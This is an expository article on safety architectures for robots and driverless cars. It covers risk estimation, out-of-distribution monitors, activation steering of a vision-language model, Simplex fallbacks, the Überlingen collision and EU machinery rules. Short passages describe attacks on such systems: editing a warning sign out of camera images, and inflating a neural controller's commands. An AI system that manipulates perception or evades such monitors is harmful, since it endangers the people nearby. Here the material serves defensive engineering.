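The probability of a child running out rises to 0.40 × 0.20 = 8%.

| Time | Microphone | Child behind the door | Child runs out |
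| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visiting time | Voice | 40% | 8.0% |
| Visiting time | No reading | 10% | 2.0% |
| Visiting time | Silence | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| Night | Voice | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Night | No reading | 1% | 0.2% |

If the robot slows to 0.5 m/s whenever the probability exceeds 1%, it slows for a voice even at night. At visiting time, it keeps its full speed only if a working microphone picks up nothing. The inputs should include sensor health because a broken microphone also picks up nothing. A program that mistook this for silence would lower the estimate from 2% to 0.9% and let the robot drive past at 1 m/s.

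Counting the same evidence twice causes the opposite error. A second microphone next to the first would pick up the same voice. If the program treated the second reading as independent evidence, the estimate would rise from 8% to 16%. A Bayesian network can avoid this by linking both readings to the one voice that caused them, if its designers included that link.

The 1% threshold reflects a judgement about how much delay is acceptable. Driving 10 m at half speed takes an extra 10 s, so if the chance of a child running out is exactly 1%, the robot loses about 17 minutes in total for each child who does. Most hospitals would surely accept that, and a threshold well below 1% might be reasonable too.

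### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

All these estimates depend on sensors and models that may fail in situations their designers did not foresee. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike a model's training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car built for Europe reading traffic signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the car's operating conditions, while a rare European sign lies within them but may have too few examples in the training data. The model may also have failed to learn a particular sign because of how its developers trained it.

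Inputs can change even if the objects stay the same. A model trained on daytime images may fail at night, and a loose camera mounting can blur every picture. Hodge and colleagues also mention a program designed for temperatures in Celsius that receives them in Fahrenheit.

One common detection method works as follows:

1. Engineers run the training images through the model and record its internal values for each image.
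2. They calculate the average μ of these values and their covariance Σ, which describes how the values vary together.
3. During operation, the monitor records the same values x for each new image and calculates their distance from the average, D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).
4. If D exceeds a threshold, the monitor reports an unfamiliar input.

For a single value, the formula gives the number of standard deviations from the average. If the training images have an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 15, a night image with a brightness of 40 is 5.3 standard deviations away. Other detectors reconstruct the image and measure the error, or check how much confidence the model assigns to its answer. Confidence alone is a weak guide because neural networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

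If the threshold accepts 99% of ordinary images and the camera takes ten a second, the monitor raises six false alarms a minute. Requiring three alarms in a row, as engineers do with laser scans, would reduce the rate to about one false alarm every 28 hours if the images were independent. Successive images look much alike, so the real rate would be higher. Schneider and colleagues report that uncertainty estimates for single images would often trigger a response too frequently, and that combining estimates from several moments helps.

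A model can also be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. It may correctly identify a visitor in a dinosaur costume as a person, although it has never processed such an image, and then miss an ordinary child in good light. Dario and colleagues therefore treat detecting the inputs on which a particular model will fail as a separate task from detecting unfamiliar inputs. The methods overlap, but engineers have to test them against the model's actual errors, because a monitor that reliably flags costumes may not flag the image in which the model misses the child.

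### Hazards that geometry does not show

The corridor robot mainly has to avoid collisions, so distances and speeds describe most of its risk. A household robot can cause harm without hitting anyone. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, divide the dangers of robots that can do many kinds of task into three groups:

- Contextual hazards depend on the wider situation as well as the robot's physical state.
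- Misalignment means behaviour that violates people's values even though the user meant no harm.
- Adversarial actors misuse the robot or attack its software and sensors.

Contextual hazards range from physical to semantic. Dropping a pan is a physical hazard, which engineers can describe as a set of states to avoid. Semantic hazards depend on what things are and what people do with them. A robot should not hand a whole blueberry to a one-year-old, serve peanuts to someone with an allergy or leave a blanket on a space heater. A laser scanner would register a blanket on a heater and one on a chair as similar shapes. Switching off a building's electricity is safe during scheduled maintenance and dangerous at other times, even if the robot makes the same movement.

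Sinha and colleagues stress that there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of hazard. Semantic hazards tend to depend more on context, and the harm often comes later. For example, a blanket on a heater may take minutes to catch fire. That delay gives a slow layer time to recognise the problem, but lowering the robot's speed would not help. The useful part of the risk posture here is the list of permitted actions, which should rule out putting fabric on heaters.

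Nobody can write down every such rule in advance, and it is very hard to define a set of states that captures both the physical scene and its meaning. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether one method can cover both kinds of hazard. A slow layer that relies on meaning can also be deceived. In their example, an attacker edits a warning sign out of the robot's camera images so that the robot enters a dangerous area.

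### Fearful steering in FearCaut-Qwen

Vision-language models can recognise some of these hazards, but they often fail to report them. The model may be unable to tell dangerous scenes from harmless ones, or it may require too much evidence before it reports a danger. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, tested whether a "fearful" internal state could help, and whether it would change the model's ability to tell the scenes apart or the amount of evidence it requires.

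The test used photographs of buildings after earthquakes. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first described the damage. It then compared the description with earlier cases and inspection rules, and rated the building green, yellow or red, with red meaning unsafe. Of the 65 test buildings, 37 were unsafe. The model rated only ten of those red, and none of the other 28.

Zhou found a direction for fear inside the model using photographs that people had labelled with emotions, excluding those that showed disasters or damaged buildings. This direction was the average of the model's internal values for frightening scenes minus the average for neutral ones. Adding half of this difference to the internal values while the model assessed a building made it behave more "fearfully" without retraining.

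Signal detection theory separates the two possible effects. H is the share of unsafe buildings that the model rates red, and F is the share of other buildings that it rates red. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model tells unsafe buildings from others more accurately. A lower c means it gives red ratings on less evidence.

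| Condition | Unsafe buildings rated red (of 37) | Others rated red (of 28) | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear direction | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Random direction | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| No steering, lower threshold for red | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

Adding a fear direction made the model more likely to call a building unsafe, but there is no sign that it became better at distinguishing unsafe buildings from safe ones. The model found 18 more unsafe buildings and wrongly flagged 10 others. Subtracting the fear direction removed every red rating, while adding a happiness direction changed almost nothing. Nearly all of the fear direction's effect arose while the model was describing the photographs. Steering only the later reasoning step produced about 6% of it.

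The fall in d′ is weak evidence that steering made the model worse. The unsteered model had no false alarms, so the formula needs a correction to give a finite result. If that model had raised one false alarm, the same calculation would have given a d′ of about 1.03, the same as with steering.

Simply lowering the threshold on the model's output produced the same number of red ratings. Zhou argues that steering is preferable because it kept a higher d′, but the difference is three more unsafe buildings found and three fewer false alarms. The study covers one model and one small set of buildings. It also could not separate fear from other negative emotions, because steering toward sadness did not work at any usable strength.

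More than half of the test buildings were unsafe, which makes extra alarms seem less of a problem than they would be where danger is rare. If a household robot had the same error rates and one scene in 100 were dangerous, 1,000 scenes would produce about eight correct alarms and 354 false ones. A monitor permanently set to high caution would be unusable there, so its alarm threshold has to change with the context.

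### The comparison with fear and anxiety

Psychologists often use "fear" for a brief response to a present threat and "anxiety" for longer apprehension about a possible one. The fast layer resembles fear, and the slow layer resembles anxiety because it can change behaviour before anything has happened.

Some of the research that Zhou reviews supports this comparison. The amygdala helps to appraise threats quickly and biases the interpretation of ambiguous signs towards danger. Anxious people pay more attention to threats and are more avoidant, although they are no better or worse at telling one stimulus from another. In signal detection theory, this is a change in criterion (c) without a change in sensitivity (d′). A meta-analysis also linked fear to higher estimates of risk and fewer risky choices. However, much of this evidence comes from gambling and other laboratory tasks, and a recent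 large experiment found that emotions unrelated to a decision did not significantly change how much risk people took. The research makes it plausible that a lasting state can shift a threshold, but it can't show that a machine with such a state is safer.

Fear also evolved to protect the animal itself, while a safety monitor has to protect the people around the machine. Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017) kept the original purpose in *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats*, where a simulated delivery rover had to escape from a hostile drone. The rover calculated a risk score from changes in the drone's distance, sound and speed and from its own battery level, each weighted 25%. As the score rose, the rover fled, zigzagged or hid. In many of the settings, this kept the drone further away. However, the simulation calculated sound and speed from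 distance, so three quarters of the score came from a single measurement, the same double counting as in the microphone example.

In *Brain-SAD*, Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) take the comparison further for driverless cars. Their program predicts how the car and its neighbours will move over the next few steps. From these predictions it calculates a risk signal named after norepinephrine, a brain chemical they associate with nervousness, and a safety signal named after serotonin, which they associate with calm. The two combine into a "fear" signal that selects a driving policy. If fear is mild, a long-term policy weighs progress against the predicted danger of each action. If it is strong, a short-term policy restricts the car to actions, such as hard braking, that avoid the riskiest neighbours.

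Rong and colleagues report that the system completed more simulated drives than earlier methods, took less time, and behaved more consistently at intersections of varying difficulty. Its main advance over an earlier fear-inspired system is that the fear signal depends on what the car is about to do. The earlier system's signal depended only on the current state, so the same positions produced the same fear even if a neighbouring car was about to turn.

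Dividing the work in a way based on the brain is useful, but the results do not test the theory of the brain, because the program would drive just as well if its chemicals were renamed "risk" and "safety". The emergency policy also starts only after the program has predicted the traffic and calculated the fear signal. A stop rule connected directly to a sensor does not have to wait for these steps, so Brain-SAD would still need one as a fast layer.

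### Caution that does not fade

Animals and people can stay afraid long after a danger has passed, and learning machines can develop a similar problem. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) studied this problem using simulated robots that look for food on a grid. After a bad experience, a robot assigns a penalty to the place where it happened. If this penalty is large enough, the robot keeps taking long detours, even when it can see the whole grid and has a safe direct route.

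Suppose the corridor robot once had to brake hard in a corridor that takes 20 s to cross, and it adds a 30 s penalty. The corridor now counts as 50 s, so the robot takes a 45 s detour instead. Each decision is correct given the stored values, but because the robot never returns, it never collects evidence that the corridor is safe, and the penalty stays indefinitely.

Caution can also prevent a robot from making progress. Howard describes robots that keep planning without taking a step, for example because strict safety margins rule out every first move. Others go back and forth forever. In one example, a robot always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest fear value. From a square with a value of 0.1, whose neighbours have values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, it moves to the 0.3 square. That square's other neighbours have values of 0.4, so the robot returns to the 0.1 square and repeats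 the cycle. A hospital robot that did this in a doorway would block it.

Howard's remedies include committing to a plan for a short time, changing plans only if the new one is clearly better, and adding a small penalty for undoing the last move. The same approach would stop the corridor robot from constantly changing speed when its risk estimate hovers around 1%. The robot could slow down at 1% and speed up again only below 0.7%.

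These fixes do not remove an exaggerated penalty. One option is to let it fade. If the 30 s penalty halves every week, it drops below 25 s after about two days, and the robot tries the corridor again. Wen builds fading into a formula for the risk of accidents with humanoid robots:

P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m − b)))

Here q is the number of warning signs within a chosen recent period, m is the number of different kinds of sign, and a, b and c are constants that engineers choose. With a = 2, b = 2 and c = 0.8, three foot slips give a risk of 11%, while a slip, a swaying torso and a sideways shift of the centre of mass give 80%. The risk returns to zero once all the signs are older than the chosen period.

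Letting caution fade with time alone has a drawback, because a quiet week does not make the children's ward any safer at the next visiting time. The robot should drop its caution when it has evidence that the danger has gone, such as several slow trips along the corridor without incident. But a few uneventful trips are weak evidence when the hazard is rare. If a child runs out on one trip in 50, the robot has an 82% chance of completing ten trips without meeting one.

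Howard argues that fixing individual symptoms is not enough. He proposes a search program that keeps altering the simulated world to find the layouts where the robot behaves worst. Such a search could find permanent detours before a robot enters service. Staff might otherwise take years to notice them, since a robot that avoids a corridor causes no accidents there.

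## How the slow layer adjusts the fast one, and which has the last word

The slow layer's risk estimate protects people only if it changes one of the machine's settings. The slow layer can lower the speed limit, or lower the trigger threshold so that the stop rule fires on weaker evidence. Designers also have to decide whether the slow layer may relax these settings, because relaxing them by mistake could delay a necessary stop.

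### A speed limit for people who are out of sight

Suppose a car passes a row of parked vans, and a person may step out at a distance s ahead of it. The stop rule can prevent a collision only if the stopping distance, with latency t and deceleration a, fits into s:

v t + v²/(2a) ≤ s

Multiplying by 2a gives v² + 2at v − 2as ≤ 0. The positive root of this quadratic is the same speed ceiling as for the corridor robot at a corner:

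v = −at + √(a²t² + 2as)

Suppose s = 4 m, t = 0.2 s and a = 7 m/s². The ceiling is 6.2 m/s, or 22 km/h. A car that arrives at 7.6 m/s covers 1.52 m before it starts to brake and has 2.48 m left, so it hits the person at 4.8 m/s (17 km/h). The impact is this fast even though the car was only 1.4 m/s over the ceiling, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres before it stops, and this car reaches the person before then. Waymo gave the same approach speed for its taxi that struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, but the other values are invented and do not reconstruct that collision.

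The slow layer has to lower the speed well before the car reaches the vans. Slowing from 50 km/h to the ceiling at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 3.8 s and 39 m. If the slow layer is an AI model that takes 3 s to recognise the danger, the car travels another 42 m first, so the vans must be visible from about 80 m away.

Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, derived the same ceiling and added a condition for when it applies. If the hidden person is a distance d from the car's path and moves at speed v_p, the ceiling matters only if

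d/v_p ≤ s/v

Otherwise the front of the car passes the spot before the person can get there. Someone 1 m from the path who walks at 1.6 m/s needs 0.63 s to reach it. A car 3 m from the spot and moving at 6 m/s gets there in 0.5 s, so the ceiling no longer applies. The person could still walk into the side of the car, but that can happen even if the car is stationary. Steering further away from the parked vehicles increases d and can make the ceiling unnecessary.

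In a narrow street, a car may have no room to steer away. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car passing three parked recreational vehicles with 0.325 m to spare, on a street with a 30 km/h limit. For their example, they assumed a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 1 s and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s². The long reaction time also allows for the car's lag in following a changing speed limit. The worst case combined slow reactions, black ice and sprinting pedestrians.

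| Assumptions | Lowest calculated limit | Average speed while passing | Travel time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No allowance for hidden people | None | 8.33 m/s | 16.8 s |
| Example values | 0.46 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 29.1 s |
| Worst case | 0.0064 m/s | 0.52 m/s | 76.0 s |

Even with the example values, the car braked uncomfortably and almost stopped at each parked vehicle. It still could not have avoided every collision, because a child may run instead of walking, a winter road may allow less than 1 m/s² of braking, or someone may jump out of a parked vehicle. Placing a sensor on the car's front corner helps a little, since it detects people behind a tall van earlier than a roof sensor does. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that either towns would have to change the streets to remove such hiding places or the public would have to accept some of these collisions. They argue that developers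 should not make that choice alone.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the driving rules that supplied the following distance earlier, handles limited visibility with "reasonable assumptions". In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that a car could never leave a side road if it had to allow for a hidden vehicle travelling at any conceivable speed. They define the exposure time as the first moment when nothing blocks the view of the other road user. From then on, the ordinary rules apply. Before then, the car may assume that the hidden road user's speed stays within limits that depend on the place and on who has the right of way. In the formulas above, these limits set v_p and so determine when the car has to slow down.

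The values used in the rule matter more than its form. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car assume that a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle will not cut in front of it, which largely removes the reason to slow down. In a later document quoted by Graubohm and colleagues, Mobileye also calls slowing for every possible hidden pedestrian "too defensive". Yet under the same document, the car avoids responsibility only if its average speed between the pedestrian coming into view and the collision is lower than the pedestrian's. The car that arrived at 7.6 m/s covered the 4 m in 0.6 s, an average of 6.7 m/s, so it would be blameless only if the pedestrian had been running at more than 24 km/h. Graubohm and colleagues estimate that meeting this condition may require driving at less than 10 km/h near parked vehicles, which is hard to reconcile with Mobileye's objection to defensive driving.

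The law gives designers little more guidance. German drivers may generally trust adults on the pavement to obey traffic rules, but this does not apply to children. An EU regulation on driverless vehicles requires the car to slow by at least 20 km/h before it hits a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden area. Graubohm and colleagues consider this physically impossible in some situations. The car in the example slows by only 10 km/h, but it would stop in time if it arrived at the 22 km/h ceiling.

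### How much evidence should trigger a stop

The best trigger threshold depends on how common threats are and what each kind of error costs. After a sensor reading x, the machine can stop or carry on. Stopping is a mistake if there was no threat, and carrying on is a mistake if there was one. Stopping therefore has the lower expected cost if

P(threat | x) C(miss) > P(no threat | x) C(false stop)

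where C(miss) and C(false stop) are the costs of the two errors. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a threat after the reading are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more probable the reading is with a threat than without one:

P(threat | x) / P(no threat | x) = L × P(threat) / P(no threat)

Substituting this into the first condition gives the decision rule. The machine should stop if

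L > P(no threat) C(false stop) / [P(threat) C(miss)]

The sensor supplies L. The slow layer can estimate everything on the right-hand side before the reading arrives, so the fast layer only has to compare two numbers.

If a detector raises an alarm in 99.9% of checks when there is a threat and in 0.1% when there is none, its alarms have a likelihood ratio of 999. The table shows what happens in ten million checks.

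| Chance of a threat per check | Real threats | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | about 100 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,990 | 9,990 | 50% |

The detector is equally accurate in both rows. Where threats are rare, almost all its alarms are false because it checks so many harmless situations and gets some of them wrong.

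An alarm that is wrong 99% of the time is still worth acting on if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop. The next table gives the likelihood ratio the machine should require before it stops.

| Chance of a threat per check | Miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false stop | Miss costs 50 times as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 20 |

The detector's 999 is high enough in three of the four cases. It is too low in the fourth, where threats are rare and a false stop is dangerous, as on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

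A stop rule could apply such thresholds by changing how many laser scans in a row must show an intrusion. If each scan has a likelihood ratio of 30 and the errors are independent, one scan clears a threshold of 20, but it takes three scans to clear 2,000. At 40 ms per scan, the higher threshold delays the stop by 80 ms. Scans add less evidence than this if they share a source of error, such as a dirty lens.

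The rule also explains why a machine should often slow down on evidence too weak to justify a stop. If a needless slowdown is a tenth as bad as a needless stop, and slowing down would prevent the harm just as well, the machine should slow down at a tenth of the likelihood ratio required for a stop.

The threshold is only as reliable as the estimates used to set it, and few operators have the data to tell a threat rate of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 30,000. That difference alone changes the threshold by a factor of three. Someone also has to decide how many needless stops are acceptable to prevent one injury. Lowering the threshold doesn't make the detector better at telling real threats from false ones. Similarly, a fear signal made Zhou's model quicker to label buildings unsafe but no better at identifying which ones were.

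### Letting the slow layer only tighten the limits

At night, the decision rule could tell the corridor robot to wait for more evidence. If the slow layer had the wrong time, the robot would then react late to a child at visiting time. Designers can prevent this by letting the slow layer make the settings stricter than the certified ones, but never looser:

- The speed limit is the lower of the certified limit and the slow layer's limit.
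- The distance to people is the larger of the two distances.
- The trigger threshold is the lower of the two thresholds.
- The robot may take only actions that are on both lists.

Under this rule, no output from the slow layer can push the robot past its certified limits, even if the model is badly wrong or an attacker controls it. Engineers can also replace the model without repeating the safety proof, as they can with the main controller in a Simplex design. These are strong arguments for the rule when nobody can fully verify the software.

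The rule assumes that a stricter setting is always safer, but there are exceptions. A car that suddenly slows to 20 km/h on a motorway may cause a crash. If the slow layer enlarges a protective field while a person is already standing in the added area, the robot stops at once, perhaps while holding a heavy load in the air. Designers therefore need to limit how quickly the settings can tighten, and sometimes how far. An attacker could also stop a whole fleet of robots, even without being able to make them dangerous.

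The main drawback is lost time. Suppose a hospital robot makes a 200 m delivery and can safely travel at 0.5 m/s along the 50 m that passes the children's ward and at 1 m/s everywhere else. If the certified limit has to be safe even when the slow layer fails, it must be 0.5 m/s throughout, and the delivery takes 400 s. If the slow layer could raise the limit to 1 m/s away from the ward, the delivery would take 250 s.

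The hospital could instead certify 1 m/s for the whole building and rely on the slow layer to reduce it near the ward. This also takes 250 s and obeys the tighten-only rule. But if the slow layer fails, the robot passes the ward at 1 m/s, and a child who runs out may be too close for the stop rule to help. The tighten-only rule guarantees only that the slow layer cannot make the robot less safe than its certified settings. If those settings are unsafe near the ward, safety there depends on the slow layer, which then needs the same scrutiny as any other safety device.

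### When loosening can be acceptable

A slow layer that may loosen the limits needs tighter control. One possible arrangement works as follows:

1. Engineers verify a few complete settings in advance, such as 0.5 m/s anywhere and 1 m/s in corridors away from the ward.
2. The slow layer requests the faster setting.
3. The fast layer checks the conditions with simple sensors of its own. A marker on the floor might confirm the location, and a contact switch might confirm that a door is shut.
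4. If the conditions hold, the fast layer allows the higher speed for a few seconds. It returns to the slower setting unless the slow layer renews the request and the conditions still hold.

An error in the slow layer is then dangerous only if the check also fails. If the slow layer makes a wrong request on one trip in 1,000, and the check wrongly accepts one such request in 10,000, both errors occur on one trip in ten million. This assumes the two errors are independent. If the slow layer and the check use the same faulty map, the check may accept every wrong request, raising the rate to one trip in 1,000. The same problem arose in Synergistic Simplex, which let a learned system's lane boundaries prevent needless braking.

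Controlled loosening makes most sense where the strict setting wastes a lot of time and a simple sensor can check the condition that makes the looser one safe, for example that a door is closed. The tighten-only rule is better where loosening would depend on a model's impression, for example that a corridor looks calm.

### Old judgements and unstable settings

A slow layer's judgement, like the slow safety checks described earlier, is already out of date when it arrives. Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Protected*, give each piece of data in a driverless car an expiry time. Every calculation has a list of the inputs it needs and how old each may be. For the RSS following distance, data about the car and the objects around it must be at most 100 ms old. A separate monitor checks the ages as well as the distances and can order a response such as braking if a check fails.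 This monitoring used less than 1% of the computer's capacity.

A slow model needs longer expiry times, which let the robot act on older images. Suppose a model takes 3 s to assess an image, and each permission to drive at 1 m/s expires 5 s after the image was taken. When the permission arrives, it has 2 s left. If the model can process only one image at a time, the next permission arrives 3 s after the last, so the robot has to slow down for one second in every three. An expiry time of 6 s closes the gap, but then the robot may be acting on an image taken 6 m back. Assessing several images in parallel would close the gap without a longer expiry time, but it would need more computing.

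If the slow layer crashes, a permission to go faster should lapse, but a warning to go slower should stay in force. The simplest way to achieve both is to make the strict setting the default, so the robot slows down whenever it receives no valid message. If the faster setting is the default, a warning has to last until there is evidence that the danger has passed.

The corridor robot slowed down at one risk estimate and sped up again only at a lower one, so that its speed would not flip back and forth. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, used the same method on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps balanced upright. A neural network normally controls the motor. The monitor calculates an instability index, which is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which a simple backup controller should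 be able to recover it. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1, and the network resumes control only when the index has fallen below 0.1. The wide gap matters because switching rapidly between controllers can destabilise a machine even if each is stable on its own.

Gradual changes are another remedy. Hoffmann and colleagues consider a protection device that cuts a car's power if the motor keeps driving during hard braking for more than 0.5 s. The conflict often ends sooner, so a strong response at the start would usually be unnecessary, but waiting until the power fails would be too late. They use the factor

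C = d / (time left before the device acts)

where d is the 0.5 s limit. C is 1 when the conflict begins, 2 when 0.25 s remain, and 5 when 0.1 s remains. The car uses it to adjust the acceleration and braking limits in its RSS calculation before the power fails. Standard RSS treats these limits as fixed and so ignores the coming loss of power. For devices that act without any delay, the method has to predict when a measurement such as battery temperature will cross its threshold, and the adjustment is then only as good as that prediction.

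### The mid-air collision at Überlingen

A machine that receives two speed limits can obey the stricter one, but an instruction to climb is neither stricter nor looser than one to descend. If two layers give opposite instructions like these, the crew or the machine needs to know in advance which layer has priority.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at 36,000 ft near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is imminent. The two units communicate so that one sends its aircraft up and the other sends its aircraft down. The air traffic controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens, and maintenance had disabled part of the warning system that should have alerted him.

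| Time before the collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 50 s | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 s | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 s | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 s | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 s | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 s | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, and all 71 people on board died.

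The controller's instruction would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS instructions would have worked if both crews had followed them. The planes collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The controller did not know about the Boeing's TCAS instruction to descend, so his own instruction was out of date seven seconds after he first gave it. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the crew continued to descend. German investigators found that the rules on which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japanese airliners had narrowly avoided a similar collision in January 2001.

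In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path. A later version of TCAS is better at reversing its instruction to one aircraft when the other moves the wrong way.

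Giving TCAS priority makes sense because it has fresher information in the last half minute before a possible collision and coordinates both aircraft. A controller sees more of the surrounding traffic but relies on a slower radar picture and spoken messages. The same reasoning favours a robot's fast layer during an immediate threat, if its sensors cover that threat. This reasoning does not extend to deciding when to move again, as the Cruise collision showed.

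### Keeping a fault in one layer out of the other

Running the two layers on separate computers would keep a crash in the AI software from disabling the fast layer, but it would add weight, cost and power consumption. Nesti and colleagues put both layers on one chip and separate them with a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating systems and divides the hardware between those systems.

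The chip runs two virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The first runs the neural network and ordinary Linux software, and the designers treat everything in it as untrustworthy. The second runs the safety monitor and the backup controller. Each virtual machine has its own processor cores and memory. Only the second one can operate the motors, so the neural network's commands have to pass through the monitor. The two machines exchange messages through two buffers in shared memory, and each buffer allows only one machine to write to it.

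Every 2 ms, the pendulum's monitor checks the instability index and whether the neural network has sent a new command in time. If either check fails, the backup controller takes over. In 10,000 measurements, the longest complete exchange with the neural network took 3.976 ms, only 0.024 ms less than the 4 ms control period. A longer delay could still occur, but the backup makes it tolerable.

The second test used a wheeled rover that can drive at about 3 m/s. The safe side reads the lidar ten times a second and divides the space around the rover into three zones. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, and one in the middle zone limits it to 1 m/s. An obstacle in the inner zone stops the rover until an operator acknowledges the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within one lidar cycle (100 ms).

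The researchers also simulated an attack that doubled the neural network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The rover swerved more and came closer to the walls, but the safe side reduced its speed each time, and it finished the course without a collision. The test shows the speed limits work when the AI's commands are wrong. It is weaker evidence that the separation is secure, because the researchers changed the commands through a channel they had built for the purpose and did not try to break out of the virtual machine.

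The design has other weaknesses. A failure of the chip or its power supply would stop both sides. The pendulum's monitor checks the rod's current position but does not predict the next one, so one very bad command could in principle push the rod beyond recovery, although this never happened in the tests. The researchers made the rover's side zones smaller than a cautious designer would choose, because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor 2 m wide. Three of the seven researchers have ties to Accelerat, the company that makes the hypervisor.

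The AI in these tests drives the machine, whereas a slow layer would mainly send it limits, but the same separation would suit both. The slow layer would write a speed limit and the time of its last image into the buffer. The safe side would check the time and apply the lower of that limit and its own.

### Rules for AI in safety functions

Functional safety standards were written for conventional software and allow AI only in limited ways. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, distinguishes between AI that makes decisions within a safety function, AI that can affect the function only indirectly, and AI that is separated well enough to have no effect on it. The closer a model is to the safety function, the more evidence its developers need. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS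 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI components, including their training data and their monitoring in service. A good test-set score alone does not make a learned model acceptable under any of these documents.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz (2023), a maker of safety equipment. The EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, says the regulation is meant to cover mobile robots and AI modules that perform safety functions. Driverless cars fall under separate vehicle rules.

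Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but six categories need an outside assessor. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, one of the six is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The consultancy IBF Solutions explains that the manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from the way such behaviour is meant to evolve after sale.

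Cristal Standards (2025) notes that the regulation does not define "self-evolving". A slow layer that adjusts its risk estimates after every trip clearly fits the description. A model that stays fixed after training may not, although most models in use are of this kind. An earlier draft, which the Austrian Parliament published, avoided the question by listing all software that ensures safety functions, "including AI systems". The narrower wording is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a fixed model can miss a child just as easily as one that keeps learning.

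In July 2026, the European Union changed its AI Act so that the detailed requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machines. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's provisions on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. In principle, a manufacturer will need one conformity assessment instead of two, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

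The same law counts a component as a safety component if its makers intend it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would be dangerous, so a program that picks the quickest delivery route would usually be excluded. A slow layer that reduces the robot's speed to protect children would probably count, even if it can only tighten the limits.

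## Monitors that pair a quick detector with a slow reasoning model

A large AI model can recognise hazards that no engineer wrote a rule for, such as a landing pad on fire, but it may take several seconds to answer. Three research systems handle this delay differently. AESOP slows the robot down so it still has a safe way out when the answer arrives. FORTRESS runs the slow model in advance and stores the results. HD-Guard runs the slow model alongside a quicker one that can stop the robot without waiting for the slow model.

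| System | When the slow model runs | What the robot does in the meantime | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AESOP | After an alarm | Follows a path that keeps its fallbacks within reach | The answer may be late or wrong |
| FORTRESS | Before any alarm | Carries on with its task | The stored results may be out of date |
| HD-Guard | After a sign of possible danger | Carries on unless the quick model stops it | The harm may happen before the answer arrives |

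### AESOP: slowing down until the answer arrives

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, named AESOP after the author of "The Tortoise and the Hare". Its quick part looks for scenes unlike anything the robot has recorded:

1. During ordinary operation, an object detector turns camera images into short texts, such as "a ball on the ground". A small language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The robot stores these lists.
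2. In service, the robot does the same with each new image and compares the new embedding e with every stored embedding eᵢ.
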